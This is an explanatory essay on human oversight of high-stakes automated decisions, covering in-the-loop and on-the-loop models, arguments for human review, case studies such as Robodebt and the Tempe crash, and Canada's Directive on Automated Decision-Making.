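# Human control over high-stakes automated decisions: what the law requires and whether it works

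## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Human control over automated decisions is the practice, and in many places the legal duty, of giving a person some part in a decision that a computer system makes or influences. Public agencies use such systems to sort benefit and visa applications, banks use them to score borrowers, and employers use them to filter résumés. The rules differ in what they require of the person, who may have to make the decision, check it, be able to stop it, or hear a complaint about it afterwards. People often call all of these roles "keeping a human in the loop", which obscures how they differ.

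### A benefit claim from start to finish

In an invented case, a warehouse worker injures her back and claims a disability benefit. The agency's software gathers her medical reports, tax records and employment history, but wrongly matches her to someone with the same name who was still working full time three months after the injury. A model uses the file to estimate how likely the claim is to fail the eligibility rules, and gives it a risk score of 78 out of 100. Any score above 70 triggers a recommendation to refuse, which goes to a benefits officer with a half-page summary of the file. The officer refuses the claim, and the worker appeals.

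A person could stand at five points in this chain.

| Stage | Person | What the person can change | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Intake clerk | Delete the namesake's record; ask for a missing report | The wrong record feeds the score |
| Risk score | Analyst in charge of the model | Move the threshold of 70; retrain or withdraw the model | The score stays at 78 |
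| Recommendation | Caseworker | Send the file back, or attach different advice | The officer receives the advice to refuse |
| Decision | Benefits officer | Grant, refuse, or ask for more evidence | The claim waits |
| Appeal | Tribunal | Set the refusal aside and order payment | The refusal stands |

Of the five, the clerk probably has the least authority but the best chance of catching this error, which is still one wrong line in an employment history when the clerk sees it. By the time the officer opens the file, that line has become a number. The analyst has hardly any power over this claimant's case, despite having power over thousands of claims. The tribunal can reverse the decision, but only if she appeals, and only after she has gone some months without the money.

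Real systems often automate less than this. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Employment Insurance project describes a machine-learning model that ranks recalculation files so that officers first handle those that matter most to claimants or the programme. Officers still do the recalculating, but the model influences who has to wait.

### In the loop, on the loop

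One question separates the main arrangements: does the decision take effect if the person does nothing?

A human is in the loop if no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, as with the benefits officer in the example. A human is on the loop if decisions take effect without that action, but a person is watching the system and can intervene. The officer would move from the first position to the second if the agency changed a single setting so that refusals went out automatically after five working days unless the officer objected. The officer would still read the same summary, but if they were off sick for a week, the worker's claim would be refused instead of delayed.

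Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base a taxonomy on this difference. A person in the loop is constitutive of the decision, a necessary link in the causal chain that leads to it, while a person on the loop is corrective and stands outside a chain that runs by itself. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Formally, a person H is in the loop of a decision process P if no run of P can effectively produce a decision without H's contribution. A default run of P is one in which nobody outside it intervenes. H is on the loop if every default run produces a decision and, in some possible run, H prevents, modifies or overrides it.

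The definition includes the word "effectively" to cover mandatory sign-off. If every refusal needs an officer's signature, that officer is in the loop, even if they sign four hundred a day without reading them. The definition depends only on the person's role in the process, regardless of whether their involvement does any good.

The answer also depends on which of a system's decisions one asks about. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop. It picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency it brakes faster than any driver could react, so the driver can at most adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. A benefits agency could likewise pay low-scoring claims automatically and send every proposed refusal to an officer.

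Baum and Laux also distinguish three modes of corrective control by their timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can step in before an individual decision takes effect, as the officer can during the five days. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews logs or samples later and adjusts how the system treats future cases. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits in advance, such as a ban on automatic refusals where a medical report is missing, and revises them in light of the results. Only the synchronous mode can save the warehouse worker from this refusal. Her appeal fits none of the three well, since a tribunal reopens the individual decision after it has taken effect.

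Failing to act can do harm in either position. A person on the loop who does nothing lets the system's mistakes take effect, while a person in the loop who does nothing holds up every decision, and a disabled claimant may be living on savings while her file sits in a queue.

Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to refer to people who label the data from which a model learns. In active learning, for example, the system repeatedly selects the examples whose predicted labels are least certain, and an annotator labels them. This work affects the quality of the model, but the annotator does not handle individual claimants' cases. The laws on automated decisions concern people who can affect a decision once the system is in use.

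### Oversight, and why position is not enough

Human oversight, the term used in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, generally means monitoring, correcting or stopping a system in use. Baum and Laux use it more strictly, requiring that an overseer be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They count this as a special case of being on the loop. By their definition, the officer who signs four hundred refusals unread is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. A trained supervisor with a working stop button may therefore protect claimants better than that officer.

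On Baum and Laux's account, even a careful officer who reads each file before signing has two conflicting roles, as a part of the process and as a check on it. Someone who has to keep cases moving is badly placed to say that processing should stop. Where an agency cannot afford a second person, they suggest putting an independent reviewer at a higher level to look for patterns across many cases. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments would be needed to show how often either arrangement catches errors.

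The main reason to doubt that a well-placed reviewer will catch errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer with this bias would refuse the warehouse worker because of the 78, even with her surgeon's letter open on the same screen.

A related difficulty is that the officer's own view may depend on the software. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary relationships, such as a judge weighing a risk score alongside separate legal reasoning, from hybrid ones, such as a surgeon who sees the patient's tissue through a computer-generated overlay and could not form the same judgment without it. They allow for degrees in between. The benefits officer could fall at either end. An officer who reads the medical file before the score brings a second opinion, but one who reads only the half-page summary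 has little to set against the recommendation, because the software also selected the facts.

### How much of the decision is automated

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes between full and partial automation. In full automation, the system makes the decision about a client on its own. In partial automation, it contributes by giving an officer information, producing an assessment that influences the officer, or making an intermediate decision. In the worker's case, the score, the summary and the recommendation would each count as partial automation. Software that only checks whether she filled in every box would not, nor would a rule that applies an age limit straight from the regulations, because neither replaces or assists anyone's judgment.

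Under partial automation, a person completes the decision, but their share of it can range from nearly all to a single click. Engineers describe this share with scales, the best known of which comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the human progressively less, until at level 10 it ignores the human.

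A single number proved too coarse to describe a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. In the benefit claim, data collection and scoring run with almost no human involvement, the decision to grant or refuse is at about level 5, and payment might be automatic once the officer signs.

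Baum and Laux point out that the scale doesn't mark the distinction that matters most to them. The step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other, but it replaces a gate, where the system acts only if the officer approves, with a switch, where it acts unless the officer stops it in time. The agency's five-day setting is at level 6. The scale does show a difference that their taxonomy leaves out, though. Officers at levels 2 and 5 are both in the loop, but the first chooses among all the options while the second is given a single option to approve.

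### What makes a decision high-stakes

The case for human control depends mainly on how severely a wrong decision would harm someone, whether anyone can reverse the harm, whether the decision affects the person's rights, and whether the person can contest it. Few people would want an officer to approve every output of a spam filter, because its mistakes usually do little harm.

Official tests include many of these factors. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire that federal departments fill in before they use a system, asks about effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. An earlier wording of the tool, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, described the effects of low-impact decisions as reversible and brief, and those of very high-impact decisions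 as irreversible and perpetual. In the EU, a system is high-risk if its use can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also raises a problem for people contesting decisions. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, so it can be hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly, for example in an application for a public benefit.

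A tribunal can reverse the worker's refusal and order back payment, but it cannot give her back a flat she lost in the meantime. If she never learns about the namesake's record, she may not know what to appeal against, which would make the refusal effectively final.

### A short timeline

The first legal limits on automated decisions date from the same year as Sheridan and Verplank's report.

- 1978: France passes a data protection law after a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link all its files on each citizen. As Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, recounts, the law prohibits fully automated decisions by public bodies and private ones, and bars courts even from using decision support. Legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", at a time when such systems were mostly a thing of the future.
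- 1995: The EU's Data Protection Directive takes the idea to every member state. Its Article 15 gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, quotes the European Commission's worry that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", to which a human decision-maker may give too much weight.
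- 2018: The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) begins to apply, and its Article 22 replaces Article 15. On its face the new article gives stronger protection, according to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*.
- 2019: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making takes effect in April, as Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, notes. It covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and older ones that they have significantly modified.
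- 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.
- 2026: An amendment, in force since July 27, postpones the high-risk duties before most of them have begun to apply. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, the date moves from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. AI in products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) traces the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready, and warns companies not to count on another extension.

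## Why a person should decide: the arguments and their weak premises

The lawmakers behind the rules of 1978 and 1995 wanted a person involved for different reasons. French legislators feared that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility, while the European Commission feared that officials would believe it too readily. A rule can address one of these concerns without addressing the other. For example, an officer who signs every refusal the software recommends takes responsibility for each one but still accepts the software's judgment every time.

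In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. They list nine roles that a person might fill.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | An investigator checks a fraud alert before the agency acts on it |
| Resilience | To take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot pulls out of a dive that the autopilot began |
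| Justificatory | To give reasons for the result | An official explains a refusal of parole to the prisoner |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person affected | A caseworker hears a claimant out |
| Accountability | To bear responsibility | A doctor answers for a treatment that software suggested |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer has a title and little else |
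| Friction | To slow the process down | A trader approves each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | To keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck |
| Interface | To connect people with the system | A tax adviser types a client's answers into specialist software |

The roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains results needs to know how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who is there to absorb blame only needs to be present. "A human should decide" can therefore mean several things, and five arguments for it recur. Each depends on a premise that is weaker than it looks.

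### People catch errors

1. Automated systems make mistakes that do serious harm.
2. A person who reviews the results will notice some of these mistakes.
3. A reviewer who notices a mistake can put it right.
4. Reviewers remove more mistakes than they add.
5. So a system with a reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the same system without one.

Nobody disputes the first premise. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) collected cases from American agencies that had begun to let software make decisions. In one case, a federal database for tracing parents who owed child support linked the wrong man to a debt of $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

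Michigan's unemployment agency went further and took people out of the process altogether. As Crootof and colleagues recount, its system, MIDAS, flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to often unmonitored mailboxes. If claimants didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. This gives some support for human review, although reviewers still got nearly half of their fraud findings wrong. The comparison was not an experiment, so staff may have handled different kinds of case.

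Colorado's benefits system kept its reviewers, and the problem there was the third premise. Citron found that programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that weren't in any law. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised its results. Citron blames automation bias, but her evidence suggests that many workers saw the errors. They typed fictitious data into the system to get round them, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds, but the workers couldn't change the code. The Denver press reported the cancer rule in 2005, and the programmers corrected it in 2007.

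Supporters of automation challenge the fourth premise. Coglianese and Lai note in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human administrators have well-documented errors and biases of their own, and recommend asking whether a tool is likely to do better than the status quo. Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors tried to measure this for bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must make a prediction, which in New York is mainly about whether the defendant will return to court. The researchers trained a model on past New York City cases to make the same prediction.

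Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the researchers couldn't score the model against the judges on every case. But New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have the model pick the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compare the outcomes. They estimated that following the model could cut failures, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures. They also found versions that achieved gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges had released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

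This is a serious result, and anyone who assumes that a judge's involvement must improve accuracy now has the burden of proof. But it comes from a simulation with a carefully built model, and courts often buy other tools. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables that its maker does not disclose. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* acknowledges that researchers expect large gains from algorithms in bail decisions, but cautions that algorithms do not necessarily outperform people under deep uncertainty.

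So whether the argument from error holds depends on how good the system is, what the reviewer knows that the system does not, and how the two work together. Crootof and colleagues call ignoring this interaction the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a reviewer may combine human bias with machine rigidity, rather than the human judgment and machine consistency that a lawmaker might expect from such a list. Crootof and colleagues conclude that people in the loop are often ineffective in practice.

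### The case nobody foresaw

1. Software applies rules that somebody fixed beforehand.
2. Nobody can foresee every fact that ought to matter.
3. When such a fact turns up, a person can recognise it and depart from the rule.
4. So a person should decide wherever such facts are likely to turn up.

Here the system may be working as its designers intended. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is sensible for most patients, but it makes the estimate useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient will disregard the estimate.

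In 2005, for example, Florida's online benefits application made applicants pick their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. The online form was the only way to apply, so, as Citron notes, eligibility workers had no means of overruling what amounted to a refusal.

Citron argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for what lawyers term a standard rather than a rule. "Do not drive above 50" is a rule, which software can apply; "drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which somebody has to interpret in each case. Signs that a decision calls for a standard include a law that says the official "may" do something, lets people plead extenuating circumstances, or requires balancing norms that are hard to weigh precisely. Citron also fears that agencies will stop writing such laws because they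 are hard to code. In Massachusetts, information technology staff talked policymakers out of benefit rules that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) turns this into an argument about legitimacy. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that loses both through automation undermines the case for its own authority.

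A caseworker who can depart from the rule to help a deserving claimant can also do so for a bad reason, such as the claimant's resemblance to a relative. Kleinberg and co-authors found a hint of how common this is. They trained a model to imitate judges' decisions about which defendants to release, and following the model worked better than following the judges. The model kept the consistent parts of a judge's practice and dropped what varied from day to day. If judges had mostly been varying their decisions in response to telling details, dropping that variation should have made the results worse.

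Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes the fullest case against a general right to a human decision. He accepts that people design every automated system, choose its data and maintain it, so any system would satisfy a right to "some human involvement". To mean anything, the right has to require human judgment after the machine has dealt with the individual. Huq finds no general justification for requiring it at that point. He argues that American courts treat accuracy as a property of a whole procedure, so due process requires an acceptable error rate, not a correct result for each person. If a machine has the lower error rate, accuracy is a reason to use the machine. Huq also considers it probably false that human officials always look at the individual while machines use only statistics.

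In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to relying on human choices, which led to far fewer being found. Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's common performance standards. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require of such a tool.

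Huq and Citron agree more than their titles suggest. Huq limits machine decisions to high-volume predictions for which enough historical data exists. He excludes those with an ethical or other normative component, and this exclusion covers much of what Citron would call standards. Citron accepts that automation is preferable where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias. For other decisions, she would have the software list the relevant factors and require officials to record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor, so that prejudice is easier to see.

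Under that division, the disabled warehouse worker's payment could be calculated automatically, while a person judged whether she had a good excuse for filing late. The remaining disagreement is about where to build in flexibility. Huq suggests that a political system can include ways to revise its rules without giving every individual a human decision. That would help later claimants, but the first claimant with an unforeseen problem still needs someone who can act on it that day.

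### Dignity

1. Everyone is owed treatment as a person and not as an object.
2. A machine that settles something important about a person deals only with data about them, and so treats them as an object.
3. A human decision-maker does not.
4. So important decisions about people belong to people.

Bygrave's article on the 1995 directive, discussed above, describes the worry that a person's "data shadow", their image in the records, could displace the actual person. Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the argument. In the strong version, it matters in itself that the decision-maker is human, so even a hasty human decision shows a respect that no machine can. In the weak version, the human decision-maker matters because of what they do, such as taking account of circumstances or letting the claimant respond.

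The benefits officer with the half-page summary is a problem for the strong version. That officer, too, deals only with data about the claimant and may never think of her as anything else. If a person can objectify her as thoroughly as a machine can, the third premise is false as it stands. Huq adds that "dignity" has too many meanings to support an argument by itself. He cites a 2011 survey that found five in US Supreme Court opinions alone, from the status of institutions to the liberty of individuals. He also suspects that machines sometimes spare people humiliation. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, reported that it was easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Welfare claimants, who are heavily stigmatised, might feel the same about an automated application.

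A defender can reply that better results are irrelevant. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a book chapter about automated adjudication, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights merely because of a calculation that they would be better off. This is a good answer to someone who wants to trade the right for accuracy, but not to Huq, who doubts that the right exists.

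The weak version holds, but only because it depends on the other arguments. If a person preserves a claimant's dignity by listening to her, then she needs a hearing, and an officer who decides without listening does nothing for her dignity. Some of what people want may not involve the decision. Crootof and colleagues observe that a doctor who breaks bad news gently adds something of value, even if software alone made the diagnosis.

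### Someone must answer for it

1. When a decision wrongs someone, some person should answer for it.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for what they did not control.
3. A person in the decision process controls the decision.
4. So important decisions need a person in the process.

The arguments for having a person decide depend on what "control" means. The usual term, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, it remains vague and contested in law. The best-known attempt to define it is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018).

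Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start with ordinary moral responsibility. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to run into the street and help a stranger, but still be unable to go. We excuse them because the mechanism does not respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly made the coin their way of deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

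Their first condition is **tracking**. A system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They spell this out with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a system would report if the facts were different. Let P be the claim that the warehouse worker had a job three months after her injury. The agency's system tracks P if:

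- were P true, it would report P;
- were P false, it would not report P.

It fails the second test because the namesake's record would show her in work whether or not she was. A system can also fail while giving correct answers. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. A system's decisions also have to depend on the reasons the facts matter. If an agency refuses benefits to people in work because they have wages to live on, evidence that a claimant was on the payroll but unpaid should change the result.

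The second condition is **tracing**. As quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, it requires the system's actions to be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. The condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's demand that people understand both what effects they have on the world and that others may hold them accountable for those effects.

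Neither condition requires a person to handle each case. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or the legislature, and a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing a bad goal. An automatic payment could meet both conditions if it closely followed the law's reasons and a named official understood it and took responsibility for it. The officer who signs four hundred refusals without reading them doesn't meet either condition just by signing. The third premise, that being part of the process gives a person control, is therefore false, and a law that relies on it may assign responsibility to whoever was closest to the decision, even if that person had no control over it.

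*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, protecting the system and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation shut off the pumps that were still cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators were misled when they had to infer it from another tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging pipe that started the sequence and had kept the reactor running.

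### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel as a human on the loop, there to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Elish opens with the crash, but wrote when criminal charges against Vasquez were still only a possibility.

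The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before its own system could respond to a sudden hazard. It had also reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one. The Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and ineffective supervision of drivers among the contributing factors.

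Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The punishment was distributed just as Elish's concept predicts. The case is a less clear example of someone being blamed for what they could not control, because the Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was partly in control and partly at fault. But the criminal case did not address Uber's decision to have one person watch, alone and for hours, a system that seldom needed help, even though people are known to be bad at staying vigilant for long periods.

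The natural reply to Elish is to still require an answerable person, but to look for that person elsewhere. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose design choices determine whether a product is safe. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons beyond the human's control. It faults British and EU law for focusing on certain arrangements that may not work as intended, and suggests assigning responsibility in ways that avoid needless "scapegoating" of the human. Crootof and colleagues think the person in the loop may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Few caseworkers have all four. The argument therefore establishes that someone must answer for the system, but in many agencies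 that will be the manager who approved it.

### Someone to object to

1. The person whom a decision affects often knows something that shows it to be wrong.
2. They are entitled to put this forward before the harm becomes permanent.
3. Only a person can judge an objection that challenges the system's own data or rules.
4. So there must be a person, with power to change the result, to whom they can object.

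Due process under the US Constitution already requires the government to give people notice and an opportunity to be heard before it takes away an important benefit. Citron argues that automation preserves both formally but makes them meaningless. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Several benefits systems kept no record of which facts and rules had produced a decision, so nobody could tell what to dispute. Robert Johnson, an army major who shared a name with a man convicted in a bomb plot, was pulled aside at airports more than fifteen times despite filing repeated complaints.

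As these stories also show, the argument supports having a person at the end of the process but doesn't establish who should decide at the start. Even the person at the end may not help. Citron reports that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Huq doubts that individuals can keep a system in check, because they object erratically and have little power against a state or a large company. He prefers frequent audits.

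Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. Involving a person might therefore restore the appearance of legitimacy without improving anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this use of "human in the loop" as reassurance *Humanwashing*, the title of their paper, by analogy with "greenwashing". They draw on Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies shirk accountability for the harm.

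Citron wants to repair the hearing. Systems should keep an audit trail of every fact and rule behind a decision, hearing officers should be trained about automation bias, and officers who rely on a computer's result should explain in detail why. Citron also wants courts to count how an extra safeguard would benefit people other than the claimant, which the usual case-by-case comparison leaves out. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court case that sets the test, a court weighs the individual's interest and the safeguard's likely benefit against its cost to the government. If an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the software and the claimant stands to lose $5,000, the examination fails the test. But if the same faulty rule has cost 2,000 other people $5,000 each, correcting it is worth $10 million to them.

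With that amendment, objections and audits complement each other. An auditor can examine thousands of files but has to know what to look for, and an objector who brings a payslip may be the first to point it out.

### Robodebt

All five arguments bear on Robodebt, the scheme by which the Australian government pursued supposed welfare debts from 2015 to 2019. Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers give the tax office earnings figures that can cover up to a year. The welfare department had long compared these figures with its own. When they didn't match, a compliance officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Officers handled about 20,000 such cases a year.

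Under the new scheme, if a recipient did not supply payslips, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the average as the person's earnings for each fortnight. This works for someone with a steady wage but can produce a false debt for someone whose earnings vary. For example, a hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The average is A$26,000 ÷ 26, or A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, she appears to have been overpaid by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and the department demands A$5,200 that she does not owe.

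In 2016 the department moved the process online and took its officers out of most of it. It wrote to recipients telling them to explain the mismatch on a website, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they failed to, or if the letter had gone to an old address, the software averaged their income and billed them for the resulting debt. The department now started up to 20,000 cases a week. In effect, people had to disprove debts that the department had not proved. It sent private debt collectors after those who did not pay, and seized tax refunds.

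When the Federal Court approved a settlement of the victims' class action in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

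The royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It established that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the social security legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet still implied that no new law was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. For future automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body to monitor and audit such systems.

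Whether a human check would have prevented this depends on what the officer checked. An officer who asked the employer for payslips, as officers used to, would have cleared the student in the example at once, and the work involved would have kept the number of debts down. Losing this friction role probably did as much damage as losing the officer's judgment. But an officer who only confirmed that the software had divided correctly would have approved every false debt. Something close to this happened in the scheme's first year, before the online system, when compliance officers still handled the cases. Where payslips were missing, they applied the averages themselves, and the resulting debts were just as unlawful.

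The mistake was in the method, and people did catch it. The lawyers caught it in 2014, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to a higher authority, and it kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn that someone had already won with their argument. The government gave way only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. It conceded that her debt had no lawful basis.

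## The final human decision in Canada's directive

In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a general rule on automated decisions, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments score each system on a questionnaire, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. The directive requires a person to make the final decision only at the upper two levels. A difference of a few points can therefore determine whether an officer ever sees a claimant's file.

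### A rule the government made for itself

The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how federal departments spend money and operate. It is not a statute, Parliament never voted on it, and the Board can amend it without new legislation. It binds departments as a set of internal rules and places no duties on banks, private employers or provincial governments.

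The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* traces the directive to a white paper that officials began in October 2016. Drafting started a year later, and more than 100 people from across departments attended a workshop in January 2018. The directive took effect on April 1, 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a review every two years. Amendments followed reviews in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

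Canada has no equivalent for the private sector. A bill containing an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025. According to Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not table a successor and would rely on privacy reform and narrower measures instead.

### Which systems it covers

The directive covers a system only if it meets five conditions, according to the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope. A federal department must be using the system, which limits the directive to about 97 institutions. The department must have developed or bought it after April 1, 2020, or significantly modified it since. The system must also make or support an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgment, and be in production, meaning that its results affect real clients. A pilot project counts if it affects some real clients,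 but a laboratory test on sample data does not.

An administrative decision is a decision made by an authorised official, under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, authorising a drug for sale, appointing someone to a public service job and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The client may be a business, a federal employee or a foreigner who has never been to Canada.

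Whether the directive applies hardly depends on the technology. It can cover hand-written rules as well as a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers. A department also can't avoid the directive by having an officer make the final decision. If the warehouse worker had made her claim to a Canadian federal department, the directive would have applied even to the software that matched her to her namesake, because the guide's examples include matching data from several sources for an officer.

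The directive doesn't cover software that only automates a calculation, but that line is hard to draw. Robodebt's averaging was a simple division, but it replaced an officer's judgment about what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and no law prescribed it. The Canadian test would probably have covered it. But the department is the first to apply the test, and one that regarded averaging as mere arithmetic could have decided that the directive didn't apply.

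The directive does not cover several institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays family benefits as well as collecting taxes, is exempt under its own statute, as is Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment. The Department of National Defence has to comply, but the Canadian Armed Forces do not, because they are not legally a department. The 2023 text also excludes officers who report to Parliament instead of to ministers, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

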